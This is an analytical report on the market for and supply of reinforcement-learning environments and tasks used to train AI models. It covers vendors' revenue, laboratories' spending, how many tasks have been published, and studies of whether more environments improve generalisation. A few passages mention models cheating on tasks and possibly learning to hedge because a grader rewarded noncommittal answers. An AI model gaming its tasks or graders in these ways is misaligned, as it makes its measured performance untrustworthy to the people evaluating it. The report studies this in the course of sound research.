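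The feature follows a former journalist and marketing writer whom it calls Katya, a pseudonym. Mercor had her install monitoring software on her computer, then added her to a project with several hundred other people. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Each task took several hours. The project stopped without warning two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Her next assignment was to rate conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English.

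Katya's first job produced rubrics, which laboratories can use as verifiers. Her second was closer to the older work of rating chatbot answers. Mercor's hours include both kinds of work, so they overstate the labour that goes into environments.

The hours fit what is known of Mercor's finances. Kan and colleagues say its average pay recently passed $100 an hour, which would put the quarter's wages at about $250 million. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) repeats figures that the news site The Information found in a financial document. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two thirds of its revenue, or some $410 million for that period, to contractors. Because the company was growing fast, it could plausibly have paid $250 million of that in the second quarter.

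One founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work, rather than finding them, limits production. Another said this was the only thing holding back the company's revenue. A neolab researcher said it was hard to find people who could run such projects, keep contractors motivated and make sure they weren't having a language model do the work. Bad tasks can waste money, and Auriel Wright, a former reinforcement learning researcher at Google quoted by Dagher, says that broken environments also make models worse.

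### Laboratories' own teams

Laboratories also build environments themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories were doing "substantially more" of this. Building in-house saves them the vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. They also know some fields, such as AI research, better than any vendor does. Kan and colleagues say that Anthropic's engineers have been making coding tasks for over a year, although Anthropic also buys more coding data from startups than any other laboratory does.

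Meta has gone furthest in making environments with its own staff. In late May 2026 it announced a new engineering organisation in which about 3,000 engineers, including 70% of its recent graduates, would make tasks and environments full-time. At 40 hours a week they would work about 1.6 million hours a quarter, around 60% of Mercor's total. If they cost as much as Mechanize's engineers, which is only a guess, their pay would total $1.2 billion a year. Estimates of vendors' sales would not include that money.

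Kan and colleagues think this gives Meta a major advantage and expect its engineers to do better work than Mercor's contractors on average. There is little evidence for this yet. Muse Spark, the model Meta released in April, was behind the best open models from China on most benchmarks, but Meta trained it before the new organisation existed. Many of the 3,000 engineers are new graduates, while the 256 professionals Mercor hired for one set of simulated firms averaged nearly 13 years of experience, according to Dagher.

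Makers of business software are another source of environments, since they know their products best. Barber and Denain mention partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and both the e-commerce company Shopify and the payments company Stripe. Barber and Denain think such companies probably help create environments or tasks, but the terms are not public.

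### Recordings of office work

Meta has begun to record its employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. After protests, it strengthened the privacy rules and let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time. Vendors have been trying to reach agreements with banks, law firms and advertising agencies to get similar recordings.

Kan and colleagues explain how a recording of someone working can help with reinforcement learning, as well as with teaching a model to copy what the person did. An analyst who has to invent a difficult spreadsheet task from nothing often comes up with something contrived, with instructions longer than any real employee would write. A recording shows what people actually do, including the emails and files they have to look up first.

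Recordings of people doing tasks can also help with verifiers. If a vendor has thousands of recordings of roughly the same task, a language model can draft a rubric from them, and a person then only has to review it and set the weights. Where a program can check the result directly, the recording shows the state the software should end in.

These recordings already have a market price in China. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a feature on the country's data companies, reports offers of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a recording of one user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete recording of a piece of office work. These prices are close to what a finished task cost in Barber and Denain's study, even though the buyer still has to turn the recording into a task and write a verifier. The feature also reports that the founder of a profitable app company asked a friend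 at DeepSeek where the technology was going, and the friend told him to give up on products and sell his data.

### Sales to Chinese laboratories

American vendors also sell to Chinese laboratories. According to EconoTimes, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies, an average of about $83 million each. Two entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure and said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers all kinds of data labelling, and Forbes gave no separate amount for environments.

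On 11 November 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an investigation that linked nine US companies to work for Chinese laboratories. ChinaTalk said that data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. The type of work and the strength of the evidence varied for the other companies, which may not all have sold environments. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI sold environments to the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these environments did much to improve their models.

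Forbes described standard datasets that a vendor can offer to several buyers, and ChinaTalk said that vendors may adapt or reuse environments. Once a vendor has built a task for one laboratory, each further non-exclusive sale costs it very little.

Dagher wants the US government to stop the trade by extending a Justice Department rule to cover custom training data. The rule already bars companies from selling Americans' bulk personal data to China. Vendors have only a few large customers, so he thinks such a rule would be easier to enforce than one on AI companies that serve millions of people. Vendors are divided, though competition may explain some of that. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that the founders of two rivals, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese customers. Mercor's head denied that it was helping anyone copy American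 models. The company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Chinese suppliers are growing quickly. Dagher cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026 and found almost no data industry comparable to the American one. 硅星人 reports that by September UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was in talks to raise money at a $2.5 billion valuation.

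### What the spending estimates count

Estimates of total spending range from tens of millions of dollars a year to several billion, mostly because they count different things.

| Amount | Whose money | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of millions a year | Anthropic | Purchases from vendors of coding and computer-use environments |
| About $500 million a year | Six Chinese laboratories | All data labelling by US companies |
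| Over $1 billion in a year | Anthropic | A budget for environments under discussion in September 2025 |
| $614 million in six months | Mercor's customers | All of Mercor's services |
| Over $1 billion a year each | Customers of Mercor, Surge and Handshake | All of each vendor's services |
| About $100 million a year each | Customers of Fleet, Mechanize and AfterQuery | All sales by these newer vendors |

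The lowest figure comes from *RL Environments for Agentic AI* by Wing, a venture capital firm. It covers a single buyer and only part of the market, and is probably too low for mid-2026. By then, the three newer vendors in the last row had combined sales of around $300 million a year, and Anthropic was the biggest buyer of coding data from startups like these. If Anthropic accounted for a third of the three vendors' sales, it was paying them about $100 million a year.

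The $1 billion budget may also be consistent with Wing's estimate. Anthropic has discussed the budget but may not spend it, and it could also use the money for work that Wing left out, such as contracts with the large vendors.

Fast-growing companies often calculate annual revenue by multiplying their latest month by twelve. By that method, Mercor's revenue was $2 billion a year in June 2026, but it took in $614 million in the first six months, a rate of about $1.2 billion a year. About 91% of its revenue came from AI model developers, but that includes payments for ratings and tests of models as well as for environments. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that builds training environments, so it evidently expects environments to become a larger part of its business (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

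Mercor's June rate and the other vendors' figures add up to at least $4.3 billion a year, or about $5.5 billion with the $1.2 billion for Meta's engineers. A total above $10 billion would have to include Scale AI, the many smaller vendors and the other laboratories' own staff, and would still count chatbot ratings along with environments. Dagher writes that laboratories spend billions a year on building environments, and in the same sentence cites Epoch AI for the price of a Slack copy. Barber and Denain's study for Epoch AI gives that price but no such total. "Billions" is probably right for human-made training data as a whole, but nobody has published a reliable figure for environments alone.

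Valuations are an even weaker guide to what laboratories pay. According to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, AfterQuery's valuation rose from $300 million in April 2026 to a reported $3.2 billion in September. Investors are paying for expected sales, which depend on a few customers who could start doing the work themselves.

### Comparison with computing power

Companies spend much more on computing power than on environments. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Anthropic's $1 billion budget for environments would be about 5% of that, though the two companies differ in size. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion would be about 2.5% of a year's total, but that total presumably includes the computing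 power used to serve customers.

The share is larger if we count only the compute that trains models on these tasks. If a company spent a quarter of its $19 billion on reinforcement learning, a $1 billion budget for environments would equal 21% of that compute spending, about twice the ratio that Greenblatt expected. The ratio can be even higher for a single task. Mechanize estimated that a task uses about $2,400 of compute over its lifetime, so a $5,000 task would cost about twice as much as its compute.

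Some of what laboratories pay for environments is spent on computing power, because vendors use leading models to generate data and to judge other models' attempts. Mercor's chief executive says the company spends more on tokens than on its own employees.

### Can a small expense be a bottleneck?

If laboratories can buy as many good tasks as they want at the going price, a small share of spending suggests that more tasks would add little. Suppose the value of training depends on tasks (q) and compute (c) as q^a × c^b, as described earlier. A laboratory that divides its budget well would spend 5% on tasks only if a were about 0.05 and b about 0.95. Spending 10% more on tasks would then raise the value of training by about 0.5%, while 10% more compute would raise it by about 9.5%.

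This reasoning fails if laboratories cannot buy all the good tasks they want. Suppose a company would spend $3 billion on tasks of a certain quality, but its vendors and staff can produce only $1 billion worth. Its accounts would show the same 5%, even though extra tasks might be worth far more to it than they cost. Similarly, a shortage of hospital nurses can stall a drug trial even if their pay is a tiny part of the budget.

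The founder whose revenue was limited by quality control describes this second situation. Meta's decision to move 3,000 engineers is also easier to explain if the company could not buy what it needed, though it may have wanted to save money or keep its plans private. The rise in task prices is weaker evidence, because a $5,000 task in July was probably harder to make than a $1,000 task in January. Showing that scarcity had grown would require comparing the prices of tasks that were equally difficult for the best models of their time.

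Other facts suggest that supply can expand when laboratories pay enough. Fleet, Mechanize and AfterQuery reached sales of around $100 million a year when they were barely a year old, and Mercor took in more in six months than in all of 2025. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was only 33% in the second quarter. A company whose customers badly needed its product and could not get it elsewhere would normally keep more, although the gains may be going to top contractors, some of whom earn over $1 million a year.

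Buyers are also becoming more selective. According to 硅星人, Chinese model developers have begun to test whether a vendor's data is worth the money by training models with and without it, and they have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be very poor. A laboratory can therefore still be short of good tasks after rejecting thousands of others.

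## How many tasks and environments exist

Developers have described collections of hundreds of thousands of software tasks, but researchers disagree about whether tasks are scarce. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) says that a shortage of large task collections constrains reinforcement learning. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the supply "effectively unbounded" because software can now generate tasks and environments. It argues that developers should focus on which kinds to make. Both papers could be right, because a huge collection may contain few tasks that a particular model can still learn from.

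### Why there is no agreed unit

As Barber and Denain warned, people use the word "environment" for things of very different sizes. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025) reports hundreds of environments in the Environments Hub, a public library run by Prime Intellect, where Will Brown works. Brown uses the word broadly. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, he applies it to a whole benchmark and says that a company's product can also serve as an environment. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026), by contrast, counts 807,693 environments that hold one software task each. These come from about 52,000 repositories, so another researcher could reasonably report 52,000 environments.

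He and colleagues distinguish three levels of difference between environments. A new bug in the same repository changes only the content. A new set of tools or a new kind of verifier changes the structure. A new repository, app or website is a new "world". The 128 software environments in their experiments cover only 11 worlds.

Tasks are easier to count than environments, but a five-minute mathematics problem and a month-long project each count as one. Some environments can also produce as many tasks as anyone wants. *RLVE* describes 400 hand-built environments that generate problems by rule. If a program can write a million different number puzzles, that total is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from them.

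Task-time, the time humans would need to complete the tasks, accounts for differences in task length, but developers rarely publish it for their training sets. Mechanize's calculation called for about 50 million hours, so a collection of one million tasks would need to average 50 hours each. If they averaged one hour, the collection would provide about 2% of Mechanize's figure.

Developers could also count the tokens that a model writes while it practises. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi reports using 1,568 tasks per training step, with 16 rollouts per task and 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens in total. That is roughly 2 million tokens per task. But doubling the number of rollouts would double the tokens without adding any tasks, so the token count measures how heavily a developer uses its supply of tasks.

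The most relevant number is how many tasks a given model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, which can differ a lot between models. DeepSeek tested models on 50 of the general tasks it had generated for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). An earlier experimental version of its model solved 12%, while the best closed model solved 62%.

The same DeepSeek report shows how the choice of unit can reverse a ranking:

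| DeepSeek-V3.2 collection | Tasks | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | 1, if we count the shared search tools as one environment |
| General tool use, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | 1,827 |

The search collection has 11 times as many tasks, but the general collection has far more environments. If each search task took a person 15 minutes and each general task took three hours, the two collections would take about the same total time to complete.

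### What developers have published

Software dominates the published counts because GitHub, a website where programmers share code, provides a lot of raw material. Chen and colleagues, who include members of Alibaba's Qwen team, started with 33.3 million pull requests (proposed code changes). They kept about a million and had an AI agent build an environment and a verifier for each. The agent succeeded 75.9% of the time. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 more tasks that the Qwen team made by planting bugs in working software.

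Other teams reported much lower yields or smaller totals. In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) got 2,308 tasks from 102,582 candidate code changes. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), also from Xiaomi, reports about 120,000 coding environments, and *GLM-5* (2026), from Z.ai, reports over 10,000 coding tasks.

Fewer reports give totals for work outside software repositories. *Tmax* (2026) provides 13,565 generated environments for work in a command-line terminal. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from NVIDIA, lists 21 environments and 37 datasets in areas from mathematics to safety. The largest total for a single training run is in *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026), where the AI company Reflection reports collecting several million tasks and keeping nearly one million.

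| Date | Collection | Domain | Environments | Tasks | How made | How checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SWE-Gym | Python software | 11 repositories | 2,438 | Real bug fixes, manual setup | Developers' tests |
| 2025 | Environments Hub | Mixed | Hundreds | No total | Community contributions | Varies; staff review some |
| Dec 2025 | *DeepSeek-V3.2*, code | Software | One per task | 24,667 | Real bug fixes, setup by an AI agent | Tests |
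| Dec 2025 | *DeepSeek-V3.2*, search | Web research | Shared search tools | 50,275 | Mostly AI-written questions | Known answers and rubrics |
| Dec 2025 | *DeepSeek-V3.2*, general | Planning and tool use | 1,827 | 4,417 | AI-written tasks and tools | Programs |
| Jan 2026 | *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, code | Software | About 120,000 | About 120,000 | Real GitHub issues | Tests |
| Feb 2026 | *GLM-5*, code | Software and terminal work | No separate total | Over 10,000 | Real issues and generated tasks | Programs |
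| Feb 2026 | Badertdinov and colleagues | Software in 20 languages | 3,617 repositories | 32,079 ready to run; over 120,000 more with setup instructions | Real code changes | Tests |
| Feb 2026 | Chen and colleagues | Software | About 52,000 repositories | 807,693 | Real code changes, setup by an AI agent | Scripts that run the code |
| Mar 2026 | *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Software | Existing repositories | About 800,000 | Planted bugs | Existing tests |
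| Mar 2026 | Liang and colleagues | Software | 3,971 repositories searched | 2,308 | Real code changes | Running the code |
| Apr 2026 | *Nemotron 3 Super* | Mixed | 21 | 37 datasets | Mixed sources | Varies by environment |
| June 2026 | *Tmax* | Terminal work | 13,565 | 13,565 | Generated | Final result |
| Oct 2026 | *MiMo-V2.6*, general | Office work | Thousands | No total | Generated from real files and copies of software | Programs and AI graders |
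| Oct 2026 | *MiMo-V2.6*, security | Reproducing known software flaws | Public software projects | Tens of thousands available | Confirmed bugs | Type and location of the crash |
| Nov 2026 | *Beam Model Technical Report* | Mixed | No total | Nearly 1 million | Public, purchased and generated tasks | Tests, answer checks and AI judges |

These rows can't be added up because some of the sets share source material. Reflection drew candidate tasks from seven public sets of software tasks, including SWE-Gym and the collection by Badertdinov and colleagues. The Qwen team planted bugs in repositories from some of the same sets.

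The number of environments is also a poor measure of how much training took place. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3 Super's 21 environments generated 1.2 million rollouts, while Reflection generated over 100 million.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how many tasks they train on, how many they reject or how often their models solve them. Budgets give only a rough idea of the number of tasks. At $1,000 per task, the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending would buy one million tasks, about as many as Reflection kept, though Anthropic's might be much harder.

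### From a nominal count to a usable supply

We can roughly estimate the usable supply by starting with Chen and colleagues' 807,693 tasks and removing those that would not help a model learn. Nobody has published all the rates needed for any one collection, so we have to take them from different kinds of work.

**Broken tasks.** Some instructions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce, and some tests accept wrong solutions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their collection still has such faults. Reflection had a different family of AI models vote on the quality of AI-generated office tasks that had already passed automatic checks, and kept about 42% of them.

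To find duplicate training tasks, Reflection splits each task's text into overlapping seven-character sequences and treats two tasks as duplicates if at least 95% of their combined distinct sequences appear in both. This method catches copies with small edits but can miss paraphrases and translations. He et al. instead compare the tasks' meanings, using a language model's numerical representation of each one. Neither team reports the share of tasks it removed as duplicates, so the estimate assumes 10%.

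**Tasks already solved.** Reflection's model reliably solved about 10% of the competitive programming problems at the start of its run and about 70% by the end.

In the mathematics collection that Bay and Yearick analysed, 17% of problems gave no signal because the model's 64 attempts either all succeeded or all failed. That 17% includes some problems the model always solved, so the share it never solved is lower.

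| Step | Left at the start of training | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal count | 807,693 | 807,693 |
| Remove 58% as broken | 339,000 | 339,000 |
| Remove 10% of the rest as duplicates | 305,000 | 305,000 |
| Remove solved tasks: 10% at the start, 70% at the end | 275,000 | 92,000 |
| Remove never-solved tasks: 17% | 223,000 | 40,000 |

The percentages in the last two steps are shares of the 305,000 sound and distinct tasks. On these assumptions, about 28% of the nominal count is useful at the start and 5% at the end. The final figure is probably too low, because a better model should solve some tasks that it always failed before. If it could solve every task it used to fail at least sometimes, and 70% of the pool was still too easy, 92,000 tasks would remain useful.

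The largest uncertainty is the share of broken tasks, because software tasks may be more reliable than generated office work. If 75% of tasks were sound, the starting figure would rise to about 398,000. If instead half the sound tasks were duplicates, the starting figure would fall to about 124,000.

Reflection's filtering provides a rough check on the estimate's 28%. If "several million" means three to five million, Reflection kept between 20% and 33% of its candidate tasks, which is consistent with the estimate. However, Reflection wanted the hardest and best tasks, so some of those it rejected might have been useful to a weaker model.

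Reflection's four-week run averaged about 100 rollouts on each of its million tasks. At that rate, 223,000 tasks would supply 22 million rollouts, about a fifth of the run's total. A collection with more than 800,000 entries could therefore fall well short of what one large run needs, although a developer would normally combine software tasks with other kinds.

### How quickly a collection wears out

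Over Reflection's four-week run, the share of programming problems that its model did not reliably solve fell from 90% to 30%. If the share fell by the same proportion each week, it halved about every two and a half weeks. Other collections of problems may last longer. The model trained on these problems, so it may have learned some of their solutions without becoming as good at new problems of the same difficulty.

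Reflection saw a similar change in its search tasks. Questions it generated with the InfoSeek method were useful early in development, but most were too easy by the end of training. It also introduced harder software tasks 83% of the way through the run. NVIDIA updated its training data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) in June and again for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) in October.

Tasks can also become unusable even if nobody trains on them. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) reports that 31 of SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks no longer had the container images needed to run them. Its audit of public search tasks also removed questions with outdated answers or evidence that was no longer online, leaving 16,855 tasks. Reflection's pool shrank during training because it removed tasks when its model discovered new ways to cheat on them.

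Some of the loss can be avoided by adjusting the difficulty of problems as a model improves, as the environments in *RLVE* do. For example, an environment can remain useful by making its number puzzles longer or more complicated. This is much harder to do with a real bug report, because the repository and the repair are fixed.

### Domains with little coverage

Supply is thinner where the raw material is scarce or grading is difficult. Reflection's pool of mathematics and science questions was 65% mathematics, 17% physics, 11% chemistry and only 4% biology. Reflection left out proofs and written explanations because it could not check them as easily as short answers. It also removed non-English questions.

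Even within software, environments are harder to build for some languages than for others. In a test on 320 pull requests, Chen and colleagues' agent built valid environments for 85% of the Python changes but only 58% of those in C or C++. Xiaomi has tens of thousands of security tasks in which a model must reproduce known flaws, and says no other kind of security task is available in comparable numbers.

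There are many generated tasks for terminal work, but *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes their quality as "highly variable", so the total can be misleading. Reflection found that the public terminal tasks it examined did not meet its standard, so it relied on purchased tasks and its own.

Published task totals for office work are much smaller than those for software, even though office work covers many occupations. Reflection's largest groups were finance and insurance, health care, and professional and technical services. Li and colleagues also find that existing environments are poorly suited to work involving several AI agents, and that researchers have few good measures of how diverse, complex or realistic environments are. A developer could therefore have thousands of office tasks without knowing how much of an occupation they cover.

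### What laboratories would need to disclose

A lab could make its supply of tasks much easier to judge by publishing the number of distinct tasks in a training run and its rule for removing duplicates. For each domain, it should also publish the distribution of pass rates before and after training, the group size, and how long a task typically takes a person. These figures would show how many tasks were useful at the start and how quickly the model exhausted them.

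A laboratory would also need to report how many candidate tasks it rejected and why. If it discards nine in ten because they are broken, the problem is in how it produces tasks, but if it discards them because its model already solves them, it needs harder ones. Reflection reports some of this, but not enough to separate the two causes across its whole collection.

Cost data would help show whether good tasks are becoming scarcer. For each new model, a laboratory could publish how much it spends to get one task the model can learn from, including the cost of rejected candidates. If that cost rose much faster than the laboratory's spending on computing power, good tasks would be getting scarcer relative to compute. The laboratory should also say whether it reuses tasks because repetition still helps or because it has run out of suitable new ones.

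## Whether more environments make models better at other work

If environments are the bottleneck, training on more of them should improve models even with the same computing power, and the improvement should extend to work the environments don't cover. Since late 2025, several research teams have tested at least part of this prediction, mostly on small models.

### Puzzles that get harder

*RLVE* has the cleanest test. Its 400 environments contain exercises such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, which the model has to solve by reasoning, without running code. Many use problems that are easier to check than to solve. For example, a program creates an integration problem by picking a function and differentiating it, and the model has to recover the original.

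Each environment starts at its easiest level. When the model succeeds in at least 90% of its recent attempts at the hardest available level, the program adds a harder one. It keeps at most four levels in use, dropping the easiest when a new one would exceed that limit.

The researchers set aside 50 environments for testing and trained four models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others, using the same training setup each time. All four did better on the 50 unseen environments when they had trained on more environments. A larger number of problems can't explain this, because even one environment can generate as many problems as needed. Variety must have helped, as researchers had already found with game-playing systems.

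However, the same team built the training and test environments in the same style, so this result shows only transfer from puzzles to other puzzles. As a harder test, the team trained a small NVIDIA model on all 400 environments for 1,100 GPU-hours. The model's scores had already levelled off after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training on about 136,000 problems. With the new environments, its average on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continuing with the old problems for 3,600 GPU-hours added only 0.49 points, less than a twentieth of the gain per GPU-hour.

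The scarcity view predicts this, but NVIDIA got past the stall with more rollouts per task, so new environments were not the only possible remedy. Some of the gain in *RLVE* also came from adjusting the difficulty. Models trained on 256 environments with a fixed range of levels did worse, even though the range covered every level that the adjustable version had reached. *RLVE* also did not vary the number of environments in the outside test, so 40 might have worked as well as 400.

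Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, varied the number of environments and measured the effect on outside benchmarks. They used a language model to turn programming-contest problems into 2,739 environments of a similar kind, then trained two small models on 8, 64, 512 or all of them, with the same training budget.

Average scores on five benchmarks rose with the number of environments, but only slightly for the 4-billion-parameter model. Training on eight environments raised its average from 36% to about 52%, and training on 340 times as many raised it to 54%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained up to about six points from the extra environments. The larger model's two-point gain could partly be noise, because changing how soon training dropped an environment that had stopped being useful also moved the smaller model's average by two points.

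With a fixed budget, variety trades off against difficulty, since a model with fewer environments has time to reach harder levels in each. Despite their number, the 2,739 environments are also limited in variety. All of them pose a written problem with a single checkable answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of adding a new kind of work.

### Agents that use tools

In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested environments closer to office software. They had GPT-5 write 1,000 simple imitations of shops, travel sites and other applications, each with a database and about 35 tools. They trained models on up to 526 of these, then tested the models on three benchmarks made by others.

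A 4-billion-parameter model became much worse after training on only 10 environments. Training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it more. Repetition could explain much of the decline with 10, because fewer environments also meant fewer tasks. The 526 environments had 3,315 tasks, or about six each, so 10 would have had about 60. If every run was equally long, the model trained on each of those 60 tasks about 100 times, compared with about twice per task in the largest run.

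Results for an 8-billion-parameter model show how much the choice of benchmark matters. EnvScaler is a rival collection of 191 generated environments.

| Benchmark | Before training | After Wang and colleagues' environments | After EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 (choosing and calling software functions) | 53.8% | 65.9% | 36.8% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 26.4% | 33.5% | 39.4% |
| MCP-Universe (real online services) | 6.7% | 11.2% | 5.6% |

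A buyer who looked only at the customer-service score would have picked the collection that made the model worse at the other two kinds of work. Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler did well on τ²-bench because it was based on existing tasks that may overlap with that benchmark. They ran these comparisons themselves and have an interest in their own collection doing well.

On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 27 points on tasks that needed few function calls but by only one point on those that needed the most. It seems mainly to have become more reliable at simple calls, which is useful but far short of carrying out a long project.

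*Agent-World* (2026) describes 1,978 generated environments and likewise finds that earlier collections improved some skills much more than others. Its own 8-billion-parameter model did better across three sets of tool-use tests. But on MCP-Mark, the hardest of the three, it scored 8.9%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 53.1%. Before reinforcement learning, the model was also trained to imitate 40,000 attempts by a stronger model, so its improvement can't be attributed to the environments alone.

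According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, the average score in *Agent-World* roughly doubled as the number of environments went from zero to a few hundred, then flattened. This result and the small gains in *SCALER* are weak evidence against Mechanize's expectation that thousands of environments will produce a jump like GPT-3's. The evidence is weak because GPT-3 was also a much larger model than its predecessors, and nobody has run these tests on a very large model.

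### Training that harms other skills

Training a model in a single environment can make it worse at other tasks. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one text-based environment at a time and tested it in others. The four environments covered household chores, online shopping, laboratory experiments and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

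Training a model on household chores raised its success rate on them from 25.8% to 73%, but lowered its success rate at shopping from 34.4% to 15.2%. Across this experiment and a repeat with a second starting model, 16 of the 18 scores in environments outside the training fell, and the other two barely rose.

Liu and colleagues found that training in an environment did less harm to a model's performance on other work when the environment gave the model more information to sort through and required longer plans. Realism mattered less. Models trained on Sokoban did better at laboratory work than models trained on household chores, although chores look much more like laboratory work than Sokoban does.

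The researchers therefore tried a simple change, adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in the household environment. After training on this version, the model scored 23.8% on shopping, so the extra text prevented nearly half of the loss. Its Sokoban score, however, was slightly lower than after training without the extra text. A laboratory might therefore get some of the benefit of new environments by adding irrelevant details to its existing ones.

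Earlier training on other tasks also reduced the harm. Training on Sokoban cut the first model's shopping score by 56%. The second model had already been trained to imitate examples of shopping, chores and laboratory work, and its score fell by only 11%. This suggests that a broad mixture of training prevents some of the harm, but the study did not test training on several environments at once.

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks also appears in command-line work. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes the Endless Terminals project, in which models improved a lot on generated tasks like those they had trained on, but little on the human-written TerminalBench 2.0 unless they had first learned from worked examples. According to the same overview, few teams check carefully whether their generated training tasks resemble the benchmark they test on.

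### Mercor's test of its own tasks

Mercor trained the largest model in any of these experiments, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, on 1,928 expert-built tasks. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that the model's success rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, or about 54 more of the 480 test tasks. Scores vary by one to three points between runs, so chance can't explain the 11-point gain.

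The tasks come from management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. Each takes place in a simulated company with documents, email and chat. The 480 test tasks use different companies and instructions, so the model could not have memorised the answers during this training.

A vendor's test like this can show that its tasks teach a model to do new tasks of the same kind. It is weaker evidence about the professions, because Mercor wrote both the training and test tasks, and a model can learn what Mercor's graders reward. A week after publishing the result, Mercor replaced the benchmark. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that the new version no longer rewards noncommittal answers. If training had taught the model to hedge, part of its gain would come from the old grading. Using the new version to score the model from before and after training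 would help settle this.

Mercor also tested the model on other work, which is better evidence of transfer. Most of the gain remained when the company replaced the tools the model had trained with. The model also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks that Mercor did not write. Its scores on two tests of difficult academic questions changed by no more than the margin of error. Practice at office tasks seems to have helped with other work that uses tools, but not with academic questions.

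A smaller model with 35 billion parameters got the same kind of training and transferred its gains better. Mercor thinks this is because the smaller model had learned to write code for its office tasks, while the larger one kept using the specialised office tools. So whether a gain transfers may depend on the method a model happens to learn, which the number of tasks doesn't measure.

Faulty software can also make a model seem less capable than it is. Before training the smaller model, Mercor repaired the programs that connected it to its tools. One of them, for PowerPoint, had returned an empty result even when it worked. These repairs and a few other changes raised the model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69%, about as much as one pass through the training tasks would have added. A laboratory whose software has similar faults might gain more from fixing them than from buying tasks.

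It is less clear whether more of Mercor's tasks would help further. In January, Mercor (2026) reported that scores had risen almost in a straight line during an earlier run, and concluded that more data would probably keep improving them. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) then described doubling the collection to almost 2,000 tasks. A model trained on it took first place in corporate law on Mercor's benchmark. But a model uses both more data and more compute as training goes on, so the steady rise in the earlier run could have come from either. To isolate the effect of data, Mercor would need to train the same model on, say, 500, 1,000 and 1,928 tasks with equal compute.

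The result is also weak evidence about the best current models. Mercor lists scores of 68% to 82% for the top models on APEX-Agents, so those models may already solve many of the tasks that were useful for training Qwen3.5.

### Few good tasks or many cheap ones

None of these studies spent the same amount of money on expert tasks and on generated ones. The nearest comparison is in *SCALER*, which trained models on four kinds of material with similar training budgets. MATH is a set of competition problems, and DeepMath is a much larger and generally harder collection. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

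| Training material | Three mathematics tests | MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | BBEH (logic puzzles) | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 51.6% | 8.1% | 35.9% |
| 7,500 MATH problems | 60.3% | 69.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| 103,000 DeepMath problems | 58.2% | 68.0% | 12.8% | 51.1% |
| *RLVE*'s 400 environments | 60.4% | 69.9% | 16.5% | 53.5% |
| *SCALER*'s 2,739 environments | 62.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 54.3% |

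Having 14 times as many mathematics problems made little difference to the average. The smaller model's averages were also close, at 38.9% for MATH and 39.1% for DeepMath. Quantity alone evidently helped little here, even though DeepMath took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build, according to *RLVE*.

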